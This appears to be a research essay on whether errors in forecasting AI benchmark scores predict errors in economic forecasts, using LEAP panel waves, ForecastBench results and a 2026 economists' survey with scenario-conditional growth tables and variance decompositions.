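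Benchmark and revenue errors have both been positive so far in 2026. In 2025, revenue errors were also positive, but the sign of the benchmark errors varied by group, so knowing whether a group had overestimated or underestimated benchmarks would not have helped predict the direction of its revenue error.

Scoring the 2026 forecasts before the year ends also biases the results toward underprediction. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion was already too low in July. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies may have been too high, but it is too soon to tell. You and Bye estimate that the two largest companies' revenue last doubled in about four months. Another doubling by December would bring it to $210 billion, though growth may be slowing.

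#### How much one year of growth can show

All the 2025 revenue forecasts in the table concern nearly the same event. The AI Digest respondents and both Metaculus groups forecast the same total, which came to $30.4 billion, and OpenAI's revenue made up about two-thirds of it. If Anthropic had grown only threefold that year, every group's error would have been smaller. Their agreement is good evidence that people in general expected less revenue than the companies earned, but it is little evidence of whether they would make the same mistake in a different year.

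The 2026 results add a second year of data, but they are not an independent test of whether the two kinds of error are correlated. You and Bye suggest that revenue accelerated because coding agents became good enough for many more customers around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Better models also raised the benchmark scores, so one unexpectedly strong generation of models could have produced both errors, even if forecasters had no general tendency to underestimate.

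The AI Digest survey is more informative about the link because its respondents forecast most benchmark scores fairly accurately, but the companies' revenue was nearly twice their forecast. Replacing the respondents' benchmark forecasts with the actual scores would have changed four of the five only slightly, and lowered one of those four. Most of their revenue error must therefore have had other causes, such as the stale baseline or misjudging how much customers would pay for a given level of ability.

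## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest survey had only one question about money. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best-designed test so far, because the same people forecast AI benchmark scores, investment, hiring and the use of AI at work. Its main weakness is that it is new. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it publicly in November 2025, and most of its economic questions are about 2030 or later.

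### Who takes part

The institute invited the kinds of specialists policymakers tend to consult, and about 7% of the people on its lists completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and that only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to match the invitation list barely changed the medians, but it can't correct for traits nobody recorded, such as an unusual interest in forecasting.

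On many numerical questions, panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in these forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. The institute plans to continue the panel for at least three years and to start repeating old questions in the second year.

### What the panel expects

The table gives median forecasts from six of the first eight waves, as LEAP calls its surveys.

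| Wave | Question | Kind | Starting value | Median forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FrontierMath score, 2030 | Benchmark | 19% | Experts 75%, public 50% |
| 1 | Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | Economic | 0.27% | Experts 20%, public 12% |
| 2 | AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | Benchmark | None | Experts 20%, other groups similar |
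| 2 | AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | Economic | 1% | Experts 7% |
| 3 | Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | Economic | 2% | Experts 18%, public 10% |
| 3 | Global private AI investment, 2030 | Economic | $130 billion | Experts $260 billion |
| 4 | LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard problems), 2026 | Benchmark | About 7% | Experts 14% |
| 4 | Value of top AI companies per employee, 2030 | Economic | $14.2 million | Experts $20 million |
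| 4 | Share of new hires at 15 technology companies with at most a year's experience, 2040 | Economic | 7% | Experts 7.8%, superforecasters 10% |
| 4 | Capacity of very large data centers, 2030 | Economic | 36 gigawatts | Experts 92, superforecasters 86, public 83 |
| 5 | Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Benchmark | Superforecasters ahead | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2033 |
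| 8 | METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Benchmark | 1.5 hours | Experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 |
| 8 | Year that time horizon reaches 8 hours | Benchmark | 1.5 hours | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 |

Other waves covered robotics, geopolitics and the economic effects of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which was about catastrophes and losses from cybercrime.

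The economic forecasts don't seem to come from a single view about how fast things will change. The median expert expected AI's share of electricity to grow sevenfold but private investment in AI only to double. This may be partly because the investment series leaves out companies' own spending on data centers.

The public gave lower forecasts than the experts on FrontierMath, driverless cars and work hours, so the group with lower benchmark forecasts often had lower economic forecasts too. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts and found that the public predicted less progress in 71% of them and more in 21%.

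Superforecasters fit this pattern less well. They gave earlier dates than the experts for ForecastBench and METR's eight-hour mark, but expected slightly less data center capacity. They also expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25% and the public 15%. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters were the more cautious group on every AI question that has resolved.

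### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The institute does not appear to have published an accuracy report for the panel, although some questions about the end of 2025 should have resolved by now. The comparisons below are therefore provisional. Errors are measured in log odds for test scores and in log ratios for hours, dollars and shares of work.

| Forecast | Median | Latest value | Signed error so far |
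|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | Experts 75% | 94% in September 2026 | At least +1.65 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | At least +1.1 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | −0.09, but the record may still rise |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Experts 2030 | Likely parity in July 2026 | +4 years if parity counts |
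| OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $105 billion in August 2026 | +0.15 |
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | Experts 18% | About 4% in November 2024 | Too early to say |

FrontierMath is the clearest case. Only 23% of experts, and 6% of the public, had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030, but, as Todd reports, the record had passed that level by September 2026. The median expert's forecast has therefore turned out too low with four years to go. (FrontierMath was a first-wave question, about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The forecasts for the end of 2026 that Todd quotes are therefore unlikely to come from the second wave, and may be interpolations.)

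The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts proved wrong even sooner. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had expected for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented on its post that the score represented five correct answers out of 15, and that the best earlier models had each solved one. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and companies test many models. Luck could therefore explain some of the jump, but it could hardly explain the 53% that Todd gives as the best score at that time.

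The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. People had solved only one of these seven famous mathematics problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But some of the low forecasts had little to do with AI's ability, so an expert could have foreseen the mathematics correctly and still given a low probability. Respondents pointed out that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made it almost impossible for the question to resolve yes by 2027 or 2030. Others disagreed about what counts as substantial help.

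Roughly the same generation of models produced all these results, so the four errors are far from independent. Scoring this early also reveals benchmark errors first, because nobody can yet score the work-hours forecast for 2030.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI forecasting systems with that of superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms ("market questions") and half from data series such as share prices. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated the trend in AI scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters' accuracy in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A few months later, the panel expected this to take longer, with median forecasts of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

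The trend was closer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, the first time any AI had done so. A test of equal accuracy for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, which shows no clear difference in either direction. If parity counts as beating superforecasters, the panel's three groups forecast it about two, four and seven years too late. If AI has to be clearly more accurate, the question is still unresolved.

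Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the comparison. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from one exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they usually discuss and revise them. The institute acknowledges that comparing new AI systems with these human forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

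A system can also get most of the way to a superforecaster's score on market questions without much judgment of its own, because participants see each question's market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that someone who simply copied that price would score about 70.9. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, including the superforecasters' median, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was demonstrably better, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

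Many panelists had anticipated such problems. When the institute published the fifth wave in February 2026, its blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the post omitted a passage from the full report on how much forecasters disagreed about what an AI win would mean. Some superforecasters expected an early win because quick access to data helps on many questions, or because the organisers test several systems every two weeks and one will eventually win by chance.

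The blog post was right that superforecasters gave the earliest date, but Good Judgment has a point about how to interpret it. Someone who expects AI to pass a test early because the test is easy has no reason to expect faster economic growth. The ForecastBench question is therefore a poor predictor of anyone's economic errors, however it resolves.

### Economic forecasts so far

Company revenue is the only economic quantity in the table that is close to resolving. The superforecasters' error on it has the same sign as the benchmark errors, but it is small, and a single result about two companies isn't enough to distinguish a general trait from the layer hypothesis.

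The work-hours forecast may be too low because its baseline was low. Going from 2% to the forecast 18% meant ninefold growth. The same growth from 4.1%, the midpoint of the later estimates, would give 37%, above the 30% cutoff for the top quarter of experts' forecasts. But the baseline matters only for people who reasoned in multiples, since someone who thought AI would assist about a fifth of all work would have written 18% anyway. Todd lists the use of AI at work among the things that grew faster than people expected, which at least suggests that 18% won't prove far too high.

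Employment forecasts are harder to score because employment, like labor force participation, could rise or fall as AI improves. Murphy and colleagues therefore left employment out of their comparison of fast and slow forecasts. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, below the 6.8% that the recent trend implied, but the researchers did not ask how much of this slowdown experts attributed to AI.

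### Did panelists revise their forecasts together?

A second kind of evidence is available before 2030. If forecasters base both their benchmark and economic forecasts on one general view of the pace of change, those who learn that their benchmark forecasts were too low should raise their economic forecasts too.

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question. Panelists again forecast AI's place in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 is one of the century (such as electricity), and level 9 is one of the millennium (such as agriculture). The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

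| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

All three groups' forecasts rose slightly. Among all the experts in each wave, the average probability that AI will be at least a technology of the century rose from 63% to 70%, and the average probability that it will be at least a technology of the millennium rose from 32% to 35%. Large individual changes nearly cancelled out, as 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Superforecasters' forecasts rose about twice as much as experts', and their most common first choice changed from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

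A rise of a fifth of a level looks small compared with AI's progress on benchmarks. Over roughly the same nine months, AI systems did much better than the panel had forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 19% to about 40% by the end of 2025. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon twice as long as the one panelists saw when the survey opened.

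It might still be the right response. Someone who always expected AI to master hard mathematics by 2030 has learned only that it happened about four years early, which needn't change her forecasts for 2040 very much. Others may think the obstacles to economic effects lie elsewhere. One expert compared the economy to a shipping network, in which a narrow canal becomes more costly as traffic grows, and expected many such bottlenecks to appear only once AI had sped up everything around them. On that view, surprising test scores are weak evidence about economic effects.

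The revisions are therefore compatible with a weak link between the two kinds of forecast, but they can't establish one. The institute has published no before-and-after figures for a benchmark question, so nobody can check whether the people who raised their benchmark forecasts also raised their forecasts of AI's impact. In addition, a technology's place in history isn't an economic quantity, so a panelist could move AI up a level because of its effects on friendship or war without changing her investment forecast.

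#### The disputed scenario question

Another first-wave question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Rapid progress included AI that outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but the question asked for a share of panelists, not a probability. The answers are therefore only an indirect measure of overall expectations about AI, which could be compared with economic forecasts.

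In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that the share of panelists an expert expects to choose a scenario is different from the probability she gives that scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20% for the rapid scenario even though she thinks there is no chance that it will be the best description. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

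The new wording corrects the report but leaves the data unchanged. titotal thinks many respondents probably misread the long question, in which case the average mixes predicted votes with probabilities. This matters when combining the average with forecasts that assume a scenario. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Weighting that 5% by 23% to get an overall growth forecast would treat a predicted vote as a probability.

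### Economic questions that resolve soon

The fourth wave should soon provide a much better comparison. In a single month, the same people forecast a LiveCodeBench Pro score for 2026 and three economic quantities for the same year: the value of AI companies per employee, the share of new hires with little experience, and data center capacity. For value per employee, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more, so analysts will be able to see where the outcome falls within the forecast range as well as whether it is above or below the median. Once the 2026 figures are in, the institute could run both the panel-level and the forecaster-level test. However, a shock that year, such as a fall in the stock market, could affect several of the results at once.

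The tenth wave adds an economic question that depends less on share prices. Panelists forecast how much the average US adult who uses chatbots would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. Experts and superforecasters both forecast about $450 for 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists noted that a minority of heavy users with very high valuations dominates this average, so a few hundred unusual people could skew the result.

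Metaculus' Labor Automation Tournament should also supply outcomes on AI and jobs, a topic on which LEAP's own questions mostly run to 2030 and beyond. The tournament will help with the forecaster-level test only if enough of its participants have also forecast benchmark scores.

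## How far a wrong capability forecast moves an economic forecast

LEAP's panelists have underpredicted several benchmark scores, but most of their economic questions are still open. The more strongly the forecasters think AI capabilities affect the economy, the more their benchmark errors should change their economic forecasts. Most expect a fairly weak effect on national growth, so correcting even a large error about capabilities would raise their growth forecasts by less than one percentage point.

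### Two parts of an economic error

Suppose growth depends on a background rate B, a level of AI capability C, and a sensitivity S, which is the extra growth that each unit of capability brings:

growth = B + S × C.

A forecaster has her own estimates of all three, B′, S′ and C′. The signed error of her growth forecast is then

error = S′(C − C′) + C(S − S′) + (B − B′).

The term S′(C − C′) is her error about which capabilities arrive, multiplied by her estimate of the sensitivity. C(S − S′) is the error from misjudging the sensitivity, and B − B′ is the error from everything else, such as a recession.

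Suppose a forecaster expects two units of capability, each adding 0.2 percentage points to growth, but four units arrive and each adds 0.5 points. AI then adds 2.0 points to growth instead of the 0.4 she expected, an error of 1.6 points. If she had known in advance how capable AI would be, she would have raised her forecast by only 0.4 points. The other 1.2 points of error come from underestimating how much each unit of capability adds to growth.

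Benchmark errors are evidence only about C − C′. A forecaster who underestimates AI in general may also set the sensitivity too low, but her benchmark record can't show whether she does.

### Expected growth over several scenarios

A forecaster who is unsure how fast AI will progress can average over scenarios:

expected growth = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃,

where each p is the probability of a scenario and each g is the growth she expects in it. If she raises the probability of rapid progress and shrinks the others in proportion, her expected growth rises by the change in probability times the gap between growth under rapid progress and average growth in the other scenarios.

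Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance and expects it to add one percentage point to economic growth. She then learns that she has badly underestimated AI and raises the probability to 50%. Her growth forecast rises by (0.50 − 0.14) × 1, or 0.36 percentage points, so a forecast of 2.5% becomes about 2.9%.

### The scenarios in the 2026 survey

Respondents to the survey by Karger and colleagues considered three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. Economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%. The survey also included AI specialists who work at AI companies and policy institutes.

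- **Slow.** AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and drafts novels that need only ordinary editing. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
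- **Rapid.** No freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent can outperform AI. It can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenarios don't assume that anyone has adopted it, since regulation or slow integration could delay its use.

Respondents gave the probability that a future expert panel would choose each scenario more often than the others. These answers suit the formula because they are probabilities, unlike the answers to LEAP's disputed question. But respondents saw LEAP's average shares as background, including 22% for rapid progress, which may have influenced some of them.

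| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI specialists | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

For each economic quantity, respondents gave an overall forecast and a forecast assuming each scenario. The first table gives median forecasts for 2030. Growth rates are yearly averages from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and labor productivity is output per hour worked.

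| 2030 | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Labor productivity growth, overall | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Moderate | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
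| Rapid | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Labor force participation, overall | 61.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Slow | 61.5% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| Moderate | 60.7% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Rapid | 59.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

In the five years before the survey, GDP grew by 2.4% a year and labor productivity by 1.9%. Participation was 62.6% in January 2025.

The 2050 growth rates are averages from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. The scenarios still describe AI at the end of 2030, so respondents had to decide for themselves how AI would develop after that.

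| 2050 | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labor productivity growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Slow | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
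| Rapid | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Labor force participation, overall | 58.3% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Slow | 59.2% | 59.7% | 59.1% | 60.0% |
| Moderate | 57.0% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| Rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 58.0% |

Respondents also forecast growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital don't explain. Economists expected 1.2% a year to 2030 overall and 2.0% if AI progress was rapid. For 2050 they expected 1.5% and 2.5%.

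### The calculation with matched figures

For 2050, the median forecast of economists and AI specialists combined was growth of around 4% with rapid progress. Their overall forecast for that year was 2.9%, a gap of about 1.1 points. The paper's abstract gives the 4% alongside an overall figure of 2.5%, and comparing those two overstates the gap at 1.5 points. The overall forecast is also the wrong baseline, because it already gives some weight to rapid progress.

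Economists' own 2030 forecasts for slow and moderate progress average 2.33%, weighted by probability. Their forecast for rapid progress is 0.97 points higher, close to the one point assumed above. The weighted average over all three scenarios is 2.47%, close to the 2.5% the economists stated, so as a group they were consistent.

The next table repeats the calculation for each group, showing how much expected growth rises if the group's probability of rapid progress increases to 50%.

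| Group | Gap, 2030 | Added growth, 2030 | Gap, 2050 | Added growth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.0 | 0.35 points | 1.1 | 0.38 points |
| AI specialists | 1.0 | 0.34 points | 1.9 | 0.66 points |
| Superforecasters | 1.3 | 0.49 points | 1.6 | 0.60 points |
| Public | 1.1 | 0.37 points | 1.9 | 0.61 points |

These are approximations, since they combine average probabilities with median growth forecasts. Mean growth forecasts would probably give larger gaps for 2050, because some respondents expected extremely fast growth.

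Even if economists became certain of rapid AI progress, their 2030 growth forecast would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. That is small compared with their uncertainty: the median economist's 80% range for growth ran from 1.0% to 4.0%. But small differences in growth add up over decades. Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the economists' forecasts for rapid progress than under their overall forecasts.

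Raising the probability of rapid AI progress to 50% changes forecasts much more for quantities closely tied to AI than for GDP. Economists expected people to use generative AI in 10.1% of work hours in 2030 overall, and in 24.2% if progress is rapid. The higher probability raises the overall forecast by about 4.9 percentage points, or nearly half. It raises the forecast for AI's share of US electricity use by about a third, from 4.0% to 5.3%, but raises the forecast for the level of GDP in 2030 by less than 2%.

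The forecasters' reasoning implies that errors about capabilities should clearly affect their forecasts of AI use but barely affect their forecasts of growth, as the layer hypothesis predicts. Accurate growth forecasts over the next few years would therefore be only weak evidence that forecasters had judged AI progress well.

### What forecasters disagree about

If growth forecasts commonly depend only weakly on expected AI progress, people with very different views of that progress should make similar growth forecasts. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability predicted 2.6% growth for 2030, compared with 2.2% for the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

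Karger and colleagues measured this more formally by splitting up the variance of the growth forecasts.

1. They fitted a bell curve to each respondent's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, once for growth overall and once for growth with rapid progress.
2. From these curves and the respondent's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the respondent must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They dropped respondents whose answers had no consistent solution, which for 2030 growth was 7% of economists.
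3. They pooled the curves. To draw a growth rate from the pool, one picks a scenario at random according to the average probabilities, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's curve for that scenario.
4. They divided the variance of the pooled growth rates by source.

With Y for growth, R for whether progress is rapid and I for the forecaster, the division is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R]).

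From left to right, these terms are each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario, disagreement between forecasters within a scenario, and the difference between scenarios. The last term splits further into each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and disagreement between forecasters about how likely each scenario is.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | 2030 growth | 2050 growth |
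|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from the uncertainty that individual economists state in their own forecasts. About 98% of the variance due to disagreement between economists concerns growth within a given scenario, not the probability of each scenario. This suggests that people disagree mainly about economics and not about AI, the opposite of what Tom Cunningham argued in a 2025 review of growth forecasts. The contrast is even greater for labor force participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about probabilities accounts for 0.2%.

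The method can produce a different answer. In the paper's invented example, two forecasters both expect very fast growth if progress is rapid, one forecasting 8% and the other 6%. One thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance and the other 10%. Disagreement about probabilities accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement within scenarios for only 3%.

The figure of 0.3% is tiny partly because of the low sensitivity itself. Disagreement about probabilities contributes

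(growth gap)² × variance of the probabilities.

With a growth gap of about one point and probabilities of rapid progress that typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, disagreement about AI progress contributes 1² × 0.08², or 0.0064, to a total variance of about 2.2. If economists agreed that rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the same disagreement would contribute 100 times as much. The panel mostly expects small effects, so if the true effects are large, disagreement about AI progress matters far more than the breakdown suggests.

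The breakdown also combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario. The economists disagreed a lot about the odds between those two, with the middle half giving slow progress between a 17% and 60% chance. The breakdown counts that as disagreement about economics, though it is really about AI. But growth differs by only about 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios, so by a rough calculation, separating them would attribute about another 1% of the variance to disagreement over capabilities. Disagreement about economic effects would still be far larger.

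Respondents may also have imagined different things under the same scenario. Someone who pictured superhuman software but clumsy robots could reasonably forecast less growth than someone who pictured capable robots too. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software than in robotics.

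### The same questions on LEAP

In February 2026 LEAP members answered a shorter version of the survey. The median probability of rapid progress was 20% among LEAP's 54 economists and 10% among economists in the original survey, yet both groups' median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5%.

The formula predicts almost exactly this result, so it needn't mean that LEAP's economists failed to connect their two answers. With a one-point gap, ten extra percentage points of probability add only 0.1 points to growth. LEAP's economists also expected slightly less growth if progress was rapid, 3.0% instead of 3.3%.

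LEAP's economists forecast higher overall growth for 2050 than the other group, 3.0% instead of 2.5%. The extra probability they gave to faster AI progress explains only about 0.1 points of that difference. They also expected faster growth in every scenario, including 2.5% instead of 2.0% with slow progress, so the two groups disagreed mainly about the economy.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the higher probabilities may mean people have started to expect faster AI progress, since the original survey began four months earlier. But the two surveys also had different respondents. Occupation seems to matter too. LEAP's computer scientists expected growth of 5.0% to 2030 if AI progress was rapid, two percentage points more than its economists did.

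### An older gap between capability and growth forecasts

Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provide a more extreme case. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when developers could afford it. Transformative AI here means AI that brings explosive growth (above 15% in one year), which the tournament also asked about. Hadshar replaced Epoch's figures for training costs and algorithmic progress with the tournament's forecasts and left the other inputs unchanged.

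| Probability by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the group's inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Group's stated forecast of such growth | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters gave cautious inputs. They forecast low training spending and expected algorithms to improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, while Epoch's range was 1.6 to 4.5. Even with these inputs, the model implied a probability 14 times as high as the one they stated.

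This doesn't prove that the participants contradicted themselves, because the model came out in May 2023, after the tournament had closed, and they never endorsed its assumptions. Hadshar warns against treating its output as their overall view. Someone could accept the computing forecasts but doubt that this much computing power would produce transformative AI. Someone else might expect very capable AI but doubt that it would make the economy grow by 15% a year. Only the second doubt is about how strongly the economy would respond to AI capabilities, and we can't separate the two using the published figures.

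If the superforecasters accepted 53% as the chance that developers could train such an AI, their 3.75% forecast for explosive growth would imply only a 7% chance that such growth would follow (3.75 ÷ 53). The experts' forecast would imply about 25%. With Epoch's inputs, the model's probability by 2070 rises to 76%. If the superforecasters corrected their computing forecasts to match those inputs but kept the 7%, their growth forecast would again rise only slightly, from 3.75% to about 5.4%.

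The 2026 survey suggests that much of the gap came from real doubt about AI's economic effects. Even assuming that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster gave only a 10% chance that US growth would average more than 7% in the late 2040s. But carelessness probably played some part in 2022, since the answers about 2070 and 2100 conflicted.

### Are the conditional forecasts too low?

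One superforecaster who took part in the 2026 survey thinks many of its forecasts are too cautious by a factor of about ten. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) gives this participant's answers to LEAP's version: a 3% chance of slow progress, 48% of moderate and 49% of rapid, with US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate the economy would grow to about 260 times its size in 20 years.

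The blogger's growth forecast differs from the median superforecaster's almost entirely because the blogger expects AI progress to raise growth much more. Combining the blogger's probabilities for AI progress with the median superforecaster's conditional forecasts for 2050 gives growth of only 3.3%.

Bayesian Investor argues that economic growth normally depends on the supply of workers, so AI that can replace them would act like very rapid population growth. AI could also start new companies and run them mostly with other AIs, without waiting for existing companies to adopt it. On this view, how capable AI is and how quickly it spreads are not separate questions beyond the next few years. This view also counts against the variance breakdown, because people who disagree about how fast AI will spread may actually disagree about how capable it will become.

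The scenarios also don't specify how AI progresses between 2030 and 2050. The blogger expected machines to replace most human labor in the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, with only a couple of years' difference. For someone with that view, the difference between the forecasts for the two scenarios measures almost none of AI's effect, because both include a transformed economy. Another respondent might have assumed that progress would stop in 2030. The 2050 forecasts are therefore conditional on AI capability in 2030, not in 2050.

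The 2030 forecasts have a different timing problem, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but the growth period ends at the start of that year. Most of the forecast growth would happen before the capabilities arrived, which limits how much even a respondent who expects AI to raise growth a lot could add. If growth is 2.3% for four years, a five-year average of 3.3% requires 7.4% in the fifth, so a forecast of 3.3% isn't necessarily sceptical.

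The blogger also suspects that respondents relied too much on past growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept that this is possible, because the survey page displayed historical data prominently. The AI specialists who responded may also be unrepresentative. The researchers listed about 2,200 people at AI companies, before removing duplicates, and only 30 completed the survey. If employees who expected the greatest upheaval were too busy to answer, which nobody has shown, the AI specialists' forecasts are lower than those of their profession as a whole.

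The economists' most common reason for expecting less was that new technologies spread slowly, and they also mentioned bottlenecks in energy and chips. Many expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of AI's contribution. Others thought that rapid progress could itself reduce output if it caused unrest or led many people to stop working. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

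One economist pointed out that the 2050 question covers only five years. If companies adopted AI on a large scale between 2040 and 2045, growth could be very fast and then return to normal by 2045, so a modest forecast for the late 2040s doesn't rule out an earlier boom. The blogger finds a return to normal growth implausible, because with AI the supply of workers would no longer limit growth.

The low forecasts may well be wrong, but forecasters' record on benchmark questions isn't enough to tell us whether they are. Published estimates of AI's economic effects differ widely. Among those that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term, while Tom Davidson discusses growth of around 30% a year.

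### What growth in 2025 and 2026 can show

National statistics for 2025 and 2026 are a weak test of these forecasts. If GDP grows at an annual rate two percentage points above forecast for one quarter, the five-year average to 2030 rises by only 0.1 points, because a quarter is one-twentieth of the period. If growth is 2.5% in both 2025 and 2026, the average could still reach the economists' forecast for rapid progress, but growth would have to average 3.8% over the next three years.

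Even the full five-year growth figure may be weak evidence of which scenario happened. The economists' pooled forecasts are much more spread out for rapid progress than for slow or moderate progress. If the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped, average growth of 3.3% is about as likely under rapid progress as under slow or moderate progress, while growth of 5% is about three times as likely under rapid progress.

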